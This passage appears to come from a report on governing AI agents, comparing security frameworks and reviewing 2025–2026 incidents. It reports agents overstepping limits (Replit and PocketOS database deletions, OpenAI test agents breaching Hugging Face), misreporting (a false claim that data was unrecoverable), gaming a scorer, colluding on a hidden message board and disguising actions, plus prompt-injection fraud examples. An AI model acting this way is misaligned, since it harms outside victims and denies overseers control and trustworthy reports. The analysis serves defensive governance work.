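However, the record is reliable only if its labels are correct. In the published excerpt, if an instruction arrives without a source label, the code records it as coming from the "principal", the party with authority to give orders. A stranger's instruction that lost its label would then appear to come from the principal. A developer who copies the code should change the default to "unknown" and have the system hold any payment that depends on an instruction with that label.

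### Human oversight through the same levels

The joint guidance describes human oversight as an essential prerequisite for using agents. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior approval from a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners say the system's designers or operators must decide when approval is needed, and must not leave that decision to the agent. The actions they say need a checkpoint include system resets and the deletion of critical records. They would also quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

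NIST's outline gives 11 sample controls and lists 48 more that the predictive-AI overlay might include, but none of the 59 titles mentions human approval or oversight. The project may still add such a control, since the list is incomplete and agents need one more than a forecasting model does. For now, a company can cite an entry from the project for least privilege but has no obvious one for approval.

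The documents also differ on configuration. The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes, but don't define either level. (The same hidden text might also mislead all the agents if they are built on the same model.) The book would have a person review irreversible actions first, including payments, so a clerk would see every invoice. Singapore's framework also accepts a threshold by amount, which could let the $4,800 payment go through without anyone seeing it.

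The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval. They suggest no equivalent test of the reviewer, who may be the weaker part of the control if approval fatigue has set in. The company could test the reviewer by mixing false invoices into the queue, but it would have to choose its own pass mark. Catching 18 out of 20 might be enough for small bills but far too few for a payroll.

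The book's record of a decision includes who adopted it, whether they could have overridden it, and the verdict at the approval step. An auditor could use this record to confirm that a clerk approved the payment, but not that the clerk read the invoice. The company could gather stronger evidence by storing exactly what the clerk saw and how long the page was open, although the clerk could have left the page open without reading it.

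Guidance on human oversight is less detailed about implementation than guidance on least privilege, partly because oversight is harder to test. A fixed permission check returns the same result each time it is tested, but a reviewer's performance depends on workload, training and what the screen shows, and can change within a week.

### What agent-building software provides

A company rarely writes the whole configuration itself, because the code library that runs the agent supplies some controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares five libraries as of October 2026. Three of them are:

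| Library | Built-in controls | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks on inputs and outputs; a trace of each run; a defined way to hand work to another agent | Narrower authority at each handoff; checks on actions; a record from source data to effect |
| LangGraph | Saved checkpoints; pauses before or after a step; replay | Rules about authority; the origin of stored information; budgets for more than the number of steps |
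| Claude Agent SDK | A permission model; limits on each capability; trust controls for the Model Context Protocol | A record from source data to effect; narrower authority between agents |

If the accounts-payable company used LangGraph, it could pause the agent before the payment step and ask a clerk to approve the payment. But the company would have to decide which clerk may do so, and would have to track itself whether the account number came from an email or from the supplier records. With the OpenAI library, it would have to write its own code to check the payment.

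According to the book, none of the five libraries narrows authority when one agent hands work to another, and none produces a full record linking source data to its eventual effect. A library's features can also create work for the company. For example, CrewAI lets developers give each agent a backstory, and the book advises treating that text as untrusted input because an attacker could plant instructions in it.

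The comparison shows which controls exist but does not test how well they work. It will also go out of date quickly, so a company should check the current documentation before relying on any row.

### How procedural the agencies' guidance is

The joint guidance recommends more than 100 practices, grouped by whether an organisation is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. Some are specific enough to check as written. For example, an auditor could test whether an agent can write to its own logs or change its own privileges, and whether the system rejects any agent missing from the register.

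Other practices restate the goal. "Implement robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs" does not define "robust", and nobody has a complete answer for an agent that reads ordinary emails. ARC marks which of its controls are compulsory, but the agencies do not rank their practices, apart from an appendix of things to do before introducing agents. A small company with time for only ten practices would have to guess which to choose.

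The guidance is firmer about where to use agents at all. The agencies say organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether simplifying or dropping a process would be safer. A strict reading would rule out the accounts-payable agent. But the agencies never define low risk, and elsewhere they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would presumably never take. A finance director could therefore cite the guidance either for or against using the agent.

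It is a good list of things to consider, and better than most statements of principle. But it is not a procedure, so two competent teams could follow it and build quite different controls.

### Why the gap persists

General principles are meant to last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces least privilege to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and the principle's wording needs little change to cover agents. The same book warns that agent libraries "change by the quarter". NIST describes its general process for managing security risk as technology neutral, so that organisations can apply it to any information system without modification. A document written that way cannot also specify settings for a particular agent library, such as LangGraph.

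Agent systems also differ in structure. In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next, so every handoff is a natural place for a check and the log is a single sequence of events. In a mesh, any agent can call any other, which makes the log hard to follow. An instruction to check every handoff might mean three checks in a pipeline and an unpredictable number in a mesh. This may be why NIST separated single agents from groups of agents in its use cases.

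Unfinished standards are a further obstacle. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature, and NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet its own ten tenets for agent identity. The label for an instruction's source is one example. According to the book, neither the Model Context Protocol nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, includes one. A company can add the label to its own messages, but there is no reason to expect another firm's agent to interpret it.

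Evidence about what works is also scarce. The agencies write that tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that these limitations make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An official body that cannot tell whether a limit of five steps or fifty is safer has good reason not to specify a number.

Some of the figures in circulation are assumptions. The book calculates how often a task ends in an action outside the authority originally granted:

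```
P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

Here `k` is the number of handoffs and `ε` is the chance that a handoff requests more authority than the sender has. With `ε` at 8% and eight handoffs, the result is 48.7%. Refusing 95% of the excessive requests at each handoff lowers it to 3.2%, and adding a final check that stops 90% of the remainder lowers it to 0.3%.

The book chose all three percentages for illustration, so these results don't show how effective the two controls are in practice. It also simulated 20,000 tasks for each chain length, and the results came within 0.41 percentage points of the formula. Because the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, it confirms only the algebra, not how real agents behave. The book acknowledges that the formula treats handoffs as independent, which fails if one attacker controls what enters the chain.

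A few controls have better evidence. AgentSpec and Progent ran agents with and without their rules and measured the difference. The results came from test tasks, but a standards body could at least build on measurements of that kind.

### The case against more detail

Some of the gap may be worth keeping. If NIST had published exact settings for an agent library in early 2025, much of the advice would probably be wrong by now, and some companies would still be following it because an audit required it. Detailed lists also encourage organisations to tick boxes and lose sight of the purpose. The accounts-payable company could tick "a person approves large payments" while a tired clerk approves each one in a few seconds.

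The objection applies most strongly to published configurations, because they depend on particular products. Tests depend on them much less. "Request a payment to an account that is not on file and confirm that it fails" would still make sense if the company changed its library or model. It is also harder to satisfy with paperwork, because the result depends on whether the payment goes through.

So official bodies could reasonably leave settings to companies and publish more tests, each with the number of attempts and a suggested pass mark for different levels of harm. Companies could game these tests as well. For example, if the false invoices arrive every January, the clerks will check more carefully that month. Varying the timing and content would help, but it would also make results harder to compare between companies.

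### How many organisations have such controls

The guidance gives little basis for an estimate. ASD's ACSC and its partners give no figures on adoption. NIST's remarks on borrowed logins and Leath and Huang's on missing threat models rest on comments and conversations, not surveys. Singapore's case studies don't show what is typical, because companies that describe their controls for a government publication are probably more careful than average.

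A survey would need to ask more than whether a company has human oversight, because a company whose clerk clicks "approve" without reading could truthfully say yes. More revealing questions would be when the company last tested the approval step, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and whether anyone outside the team has seen the records. The survey's funding also matters, because a firm that sells approval software benefits from alarming results.

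## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Incidents can supply some of the evidence that surveys lack, because investigators can check which controls were running when something went wrong. But they are a biased sample, because companies disclose only the incidents they notice and then choose or are required to report. It is also an inference that a missing control would have prevented an incident, unless someone has tested it.

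### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function. He had discovered the deletion during his trial of the product, and he described it in public posts.

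ARC covers this situation, because its register includes the deletion of database tables. Lemkin's freeze on changes was only an instruction to the model. Nothing enforced it, and the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which would probably have protected the records however the agent interpreted its instructions. A runtime rule that held deletions for a person's approval would probably have worked too.

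The false statement about recovery could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. A company therefore needs evidence about an incident from a source other than the agent that caused it.

A similar failure happened ten months later at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If he is right, the missing controls were least privilege and an approval step. Backups that the agent could not reach would have limited the damage even if those two controls had failed.

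### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

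The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden answer alone and without internet access. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

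The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions in order to cheat. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained their answers illegitimately and believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

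OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board's existence |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
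| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown party's agent | OpenAI made the connection four days later |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready. Hugging Face had meanwhile contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

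### Which controls would have helped OpenAI

All five approaches covered some part of this situation, but capability thresholds have a timing problem. A developer runs a test like ExploitGym partly to find out which safeguards a model needs, so the test comes before the safeguards that its result would trigger. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. To avoid the problem, a developer would have to prepare for the worst plausible result before starting the test.

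A threat model that treated the agents as untrusted would have helped if it had also covered what they could do as a group, because assessing only what one agent could do would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that probably none of them could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

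The clearest missing control was runtime monitoring. OpenAI uses software to monitor the reasoning that its models write down as they work. This monitoring already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about this incident. An alert also doesn't stop an agent by itself, as the decision of 27 June shows. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

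Instructions also seem to have some value. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. But agents in the incident wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and then did it anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined the attack. Better instructions might have reduced the number of attackers, but it would still have been unwise to depend on them.

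Identity controls have a mixed record here. An identity-related alert finally exposed the activity inside OpenAI. At Hugging Face, however, the agents began with working credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. Giving every OpenAI agent its own identity would have made OpenAI's investigation easier, but that identity would not show up when an agent used someone else's credentials.

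Audit records were also less reliable than they looked. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale and apparently to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. A log that the agent cannot write to, which NIST's identity tenets call for, would be a more reliable record.

Poor communication between teams contributed to the lifecycle failure. One team saw the message board in May, but another restarted the evaluations in July without understanding what the board meant. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

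Assigning agents impossible tasks is a cause that gets little attention in any of the five approaches. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways. Removing every unsolved task would be a poor remedy, because some may only be hard, and hard tasks are the reason for running the test. OpenAI is instead training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks broken. The accounts-payable company could similarly make "I could not pay this invoice" an acceptable result.

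### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare files

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April. A breach in April would have gone undisclosed for at least three months, long enough for a victim to lose the logs it needs. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests.

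An evaluation of this kind needs a limit on the network as well as on the model. When the task is to attack a computer, the error is attacking the wrong target. A rule that blocks all hacking would end the test, but a short list of permitted addresses would let it proceed while blocking access to real organisations. The team could also try to reach an outside system from the test environment before each run, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. These ordinary configuration and testing measures would plausibly have helped more than another statement of principle.

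In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) points out that the notice came late.

Controls that focus on irreversible changes could miss a case like this, because the harm comes from disclosure and opening a file changes nothing on the portal. ARC covers internet access as a capability, and least privilege would limit an agent to the sites its task requires. The portal's own access checks also matter, but the agent's operator does not control them.

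### What happens in tests and what happens in use

The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches happened during evaluation. Much of the guidance on agents, including Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, is mainly for organisations that deploy them. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices cannot fix a model developer's sandbox. It can learn more directly from the Replit and PocketOS incidents, in which an agent in ordinary use had more access than it needed.

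Rates from tests do not carry over to everyday use either. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. One AI laboratory, by contrast, disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, mostly reflecting differences in the kind of test and in what counts as an incident.

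IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident. That figure could include anything from a brief disruption to the loss of a database, so readers can infer little from it about how severe the incidents were.

### Ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

The US government responded on 16 October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The document comes from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to deployers.

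This table draws on the document and on a legal analysis in the National Law Review. Its last column is inference.

| Stage | Practices | Example of a recommendation | Possible effect on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Expect agents to find and exploit flaws often | OpenAI might have treated a service that agents shared as a channel between them |
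| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protection of the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs | Monitors would have covered the evaluations |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | The evaluation might have stopped in June |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether new controls catch it | OpenAI might have delayed the restart in July |
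| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify every party whose systems the agents compromised, even if it was not the final target | Modal's customer would receive notice as well as Hugging Face |

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. A near-miss is an event that posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of such an incident but did not become one. A cybersecurity incident endangers information or a computer system, or breaks the law or security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, and a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was.

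Under this definition, a control incident does not need an outside victim. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June was arguably an incident already, because agents had broken out of the isolation OpenAI imposed on them. Using the definition would have given staff a reason to act before anything happened to Hugging Face. But the definition depends on the word "significant", and NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale to future work, so for now each organisation has to set its own.

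### When an attacker gives the instruction

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A footnote therefore classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, and says they are not the primary cause of a control incident. For the accounts-payable agent, the definitions would probably work like this:

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
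| Hidden text in an email leads the agent to pay $4,800 to a fraudster | Cybersecurity incident, because an attacker directed the payment |
| The agent splits a $7,000 invoice to avoid an absent approver | Control incident, if the company considers it significant |
| The agent tries to split the invoice, but the payment program holds both halves | Near-miss |
| The payment program refuses the fraudster's $4,800, and the agent finds another way to send it | Unclear, because the attacker chose the goal and the agent chose the method |

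The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. If agents exceed their tasks without outside influence, the developer may need to change how it trains them. If a stranger's email caused the problem, the company should first limit what such an email can make an agent do. Counting the two together would also make it harder to tell whether models were becoming more or less likely to misbehave on their own.

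The classification is less useful in the first hour of a response. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes this objection in an article the company sponsored on BleepingComputer. According to Lebanon 24's Arabic summary, the expert says investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident occurs, but they do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The company in the example would see two unwanted payments. In both cases, it should stop the agent and secure its credentials first, then classify the incident later.

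Messages between agents are harder to classify. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because running code on the platform seemed unauthorised. It continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Both worked for the same operator, so the action was presumably still uninstructed. If the second agent had belonged to another firm, investigators would have to decide whether it was an "adversarial source", and the definition contains no criteria for deciding this.

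How a company classifies an incident can also affect whether it reports it. The practices encourage organisations to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA, after making any legally required reports. A company that blamed an ambiguous case on prompt injection could leave it out of these voluntary reports. NIST may eventually narrow this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting its updated incident-response guidance into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

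### Do the practices neglect victims and identity?

Parnes argues that the practices leave outside victims exposed and pay too little attention to identity. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response and benefits if organisations decide they are poorly prepared for such attacks. His criticism is still worth checking against the practices.

The claim about victims is only partly right. Practice 8 recommends telling affected parties and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people handling their response. Under practice 2, operators should set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the final practice calls for telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

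All of this, though, depends on the operator noticing the incident, recognising its own agents and deciding to follow voluntary advice. Hugging Face would have gained little from a reporting channel at OpenAI during the days when it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The owner of the Medicare portal would not know when to expect a message under either an "as early as feasible" standard or a general duty to notify. The practices would be more useful to victims if they set a deadline for the first notice that applied even when the operator could not yet explain what had happened.

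The document can fairly be defended on the grounds that it is for organisations that run agents, but no equivalent exists yet for victims. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would set a deadline for a small group of companies, but would not by itself guarantee that they told a victim like Hugging Face.

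The criticism about identity is weaker if it concerns what the document mentions, because the practices include least privilege and revoking any credentials that an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The BeyondTrust expert considers identity the strongest part of the guidance, although the guidance seldom uses the word. The expert and the critic, whose companies both sell security services, reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same practices.

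Parnes has a stronger argument about what the practices require. None of the ten measures under practice 1 requires each agent to have its own identity, which NIST made one of its design tenets later the same month. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop where participants called for better control of the accounts and credentials that agents use, and for stronger contract terms on how suppliers notify customers of incidents.

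Both criticisms apply to the advice to revoke credentials. OpenAI could revoke its own, but only Hugging Face could revoke the ones it had issued to its users, some of whom may not have known that their credentials were exposed. An operator therefore cannot fully contain such an incident until it has told the outsiders involved, so notifying victims belongs in the response stage as well as in the report.

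## Where the approaches overlap, conflict and leave gaps

To contain a stolen credential, a company needs a log of what the agent did, a way to revoke its access and someone with the authority to call the other organisation involved. These come from different approaches. The table compares all five approaches, and its last column shows what happens under each when an email contains hidden instructions for the accounts-payable agent to pay $4,800 into a stranger's account.

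| Approach | What it governs | When the decision is made | Who decides | Evidence it leaves | What it cannot see | Result on the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | The agent's possible actions, or the model's measured ability | Before deployment or release | A governance team, or the model's developer | Capability lists, risk scores, test results | Whose request the agent is carrying out | Offers a suitable control, but the team may set the risk aside |
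| Threat modelling | Routes to failure | During design, and after changes | Developers and security staff | A diagram, ranked threats, attack tests | Failures that nobody imagined | Found, if the team knows about prompt injection |
| Identity and authorisation | Whose authority the agent uses, and how far it reaches | At each request | An authorisation server and the service receiving the request | Tokens, and logs that name the person and the agent | Who influenced the request | Passes, unless the permission restricts the account |
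| Runtime enforcement | Single actions and sequences of actions | Just before each action | A rule checker, sometimes a person | A log of proposals and decisions | Actions that bypass the checker | Stopped, if a rule covers the account |
| Lifecycle governance | Duties, approvals and changes | At each stage of the agent's life | Named owners and managers | Approvals, baselines, test results | A single payment between reviews | Not stopped directly, but someone owns the rule that would stop it |

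Four of the five approaches can lead a careful company to the same control, a separate program that pays only accounts on file. This program can be a payment controller in ARC, a mitigation in a threat model, a limit on the agent's permissions or a rule in the enforcement software. Lifecycle governance assigns someone to approve, test and maintain it. But the company itself has to think of checking the account number, and it could still lose the money if it adopted ARC's controller and the Coalition for Secure AI's sample payment rule as published.

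Some of the advice conflicts. One of ARC's controls has the user confirm every transaction, while NIST warns against relying too much on human approval. A company that follows both has to decide which transactions are unusual enough to need a person's approval.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Complaints about fragmentation often combine three separate problems. Authors use the same word differently, which a shared glossary would fix. A glossary would not fill gaps in responsibility between teams or organisations, or make evidence from one framework usable in another.

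"Capability" can mean an agent's possible actions or its model's measured ability, and authors define the word differently even when they apply it to agents. Khoo and colleagues call an action such as searching the internet a capability and treat the tool that performs it as a component. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) defines an agent's capability set as its model and every tool it can call. In robotics, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses "Capability Package" for a unit of software that an agent can run.

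Suppose the accounts-payable company replaces its exchange-rate service with a competitor's. The agent's capabilities have not changed under ARC, but they have under Zhou's definition, so the agent needs a new approval. An engineer who tells an auditor that "the agent's capabilities are the same" could be right under ARC but in breach of Zhou's framework.

When one agent's work starts another team's process, there may be no one responsible for the combined process. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where checking a patient's insurance can start a claims process that also affects the review of whether care is necessary. If each department adds its own agent, each agent can have an owner while the whole process has none. In a documented case from OpenAI's tests in 2026, one team discovered the agents' message board, but another team still restarted the evaluations.

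OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, provides the best example of evidence that does not transfer. Its traces store each step of an agent's work with the inputs, outputs and a reference to the step that caused it, which is what an engineer needs to find a fault. Zhou analysed a public collection of 10,796 such traces from an NVIDIA research assistant under 22 kinds of attack, and identified three problems with using them as evidence. Anyone with access to the storage can alter or delete a step without leaving a sign. The traces name functions but do not prove which agent ran them. They also store inputs and outputs in full, so they can expose confidential data.

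The log that Zhou proposes has the opposite problem. It stores only hashes, which are short codes calculated from each message that change if the message changes. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that an email is the one the agent received, but not to find out what the email said. If nobody kept the email, the company can prove that its agent received something, but not that the message contained a fraudster's instruction. The company therefore needs both kinds of record and a way to match them.

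### A certificate that outlives its tools

Zhou focuses on the "capability-identity gap" between identity controls and lifecycle governance. An agent's certificate is a signed record that ties its identity to a cryptographic key. For example, an agent might receive a certificate when it can only write and test code, then later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The certificate is still valid because the key hasn't changed. Services that accepted the certificate for a coding agent will still accept it, even though the agent now reads web pages written by strangers.

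The same thing could happen at the accounts-payable company if a developer gave the agent a tool for editing supplier records. The lifecycle baseline would show the difference, but the payment service checks the certificate, not the baseline, so it would keep accepting payments from an agent the finance director never approved.

Zhou traces the problem to two kinds of text that a language model processes in the same way. Descriptions of tools determine what an agent could do, and they change rarely. Users' messages and other working material influence what it chooses to do, and they change all the time. The software around the model can tell them apart, so it can demand a new approval when the tools change without demanding one for every message. From this distinction come three requirements:

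| Requirement | What it demands | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Capability integrity | The agent's identity covers its model and every tool, and any change requires a new authorisation | A certificate containing a hash of the agent's list of tools |
| Behavioural verifiability | Someone can check that the agent ran the model it claims to run | Secure hardware, or running the model again on the same input |
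| Interaction auditability | Nobody can secretly alter the record of what agents sent each other | A log in which both parties sign each entry and each entry contains a hash of the one before |

For the certificate, software lists each tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code, and then calculates one hash for the whole list:

```
H = SHA-256( list of (name, version, code hash, permissions) )
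```

When the agent asks for access, the verifier recalculates `H` from the agent's current tools and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. It also checks that every certificate in the chain is genuine, that each agent has no more authority than whoever delegated to it, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. Adding the tool for supplier records would change `H`, so the agent could not pay anyone until a person or the organisation approved a new certificate.

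Zhou's claim that no existing framework detects such changes is probably too strong. The Coalition for Secure AI's check, which compares a running agent with a signed list of approved components, has a similar effect if the list includes the tools. Zhou's version is more precise about what the list must contain.

### What the remedy achieved in tests

Zhou, the paper's only author, works for Genupixel Technology and tested a prototype built for the paper. Checking a chain of certificates took about 0.1 milliseconds. In a group of five agents making real calls to Anthropic's Claude models, the governance steps together added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. The prototype raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs. It detected all seven attacks Zhou tried on the group, including an added tool, a tool with altered code and a changed log.

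The tests for other attacks were weaker, and nine were unit tests, which check that a piece of code rejects a prepared example. They don't show whether the system withstands someone looking for a way in. If an agent reads material containing hidden instructions, the log helps an investigator find where the text entered, but the design does not block the attack. The $4,800 fraud would therefore pass every check, because the agent has its approved tools, runs its approved model and signs an accurate record.

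The second requirement, verifying behaviour, is the hardest to meet. Secure hardware is not available for most commercial models, so Zhou proposes running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the two outputs. If an unauthorised substitute passes `n` such checks, this formula limits how often it can behave differently:

```
ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

Here `ε` is the share of inputs on which the substitute's output would fail the comparison, and `α` is 0.01 for 99% confidence. After 50 successful checks, `ε` is at most about 9%. For an agent that handles 200 invoices a day, up to 18 could fail each day. After 500 successful checks, the upper limit is just under 1%, or about two invoices a day, which could cost $9,600 at $4,800 each. The formula assumes that the checks are a random sample of the agent's real work.

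The comparison itself is unreliable, because honest models do not always repeat themselves. Zhou ran nine models from seven providers several times on the same prompts and measured the share of characters that matched. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Of the four similarity measures tested, the best at telling a repeated model from a different one still had a rate of false alarms and a rate of misses that added up to about 41%. (This follows from its published score of 0.592 on Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.)

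In the test with five agents, Zhou required a match of at least 0.85. The agent under attack was supposed to run Claude Sonnet 4. That model averaged only 0.823 in the repetition study, so some of its genuine repetitions must have scored below 0.85 and would trigger false alarms at that threshold. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more substitute models through.

Matching characters is also the wrong test for payments. A fraudulent 1,000-character payment order that differs from the real one only in ten digits of the account number would match 99% of its characters and pass. Comparing the account, amount and invoice exactly would work better. Running the model again would not expose the hidden-text fraud either, since the genuine model would read the same email and might well make the same payment.

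### What it would cost to run

The 0.02% figure leaves out running the model again, which is the step that takes the most computing. The added 10 milliseconds cannot include it, because the models take nearly all of the 60 seconds to answer. Zhou says elsewhere that fully verifying an agent with unrestricted abilities takes at least as much computing as the original work, so at most half of the total computing goes to useful work. Checking a sample takes less computing but gives only the statistical assurance described above.

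A company may not want to show a business partner every tool its agent uses. A more elaborate form of signature lets the agent prove that it has a valid certificate without revealing the whole list of tools. Checking that proof takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1, which is still short compared with a typical tool call of 50 to 500 milliseconds.

The time people spend approving changes may matter more. With ten tools that each change weekly, the company would need about 520 new certificates a year. Zhou calls this negligible because each takes less than 0.1 milliseconds of computing, but the first requirement also calls for explicit authorisation. Someone would have to make about two decisions every working day, and may soon approve updates without reading them. The company would also have to choose between delaying a security update and stopping payments until someone approves it.

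The suggested solution is to approve a range of versions and renew short-lived certificates automatically. This reduces the work but partly reopens the gap, because a new version within the range could behave differently and nobody would have reviewed it. A reasonable compromise would be to renew automatically for the exchange-rate service and have a person decide for anything that can pay money or edit supplier records.

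Two limits remain however often people review the certificates. If a tool's code is secret, the hash `H` covers only the tool's public description, so the supplier can change how the tool works without changing `H`. Also, if an agent can run code, the certificate records that ability but doesn't show which programs the agent will write.

### Authors who compare their own frameworks

Papers that propose frameworks often include a table comparing them with rivals, usually on criteria the author chose. These tables are less one-sided than one might expect, but many of the faults they list are failures to do something the rival framework never attempted.

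Khoo and colleagues compare ARC with dimensional governance, OWASP's guide and Google's guidance on secure agents. They rate both ARC and OWASP's guide "medium–high" for how specific their instructions are and "strong" for their coverage of agents. They rate dimensional governance lower for specific instructions, which is consistent with their view that it is hard to put into practice. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not trial results.

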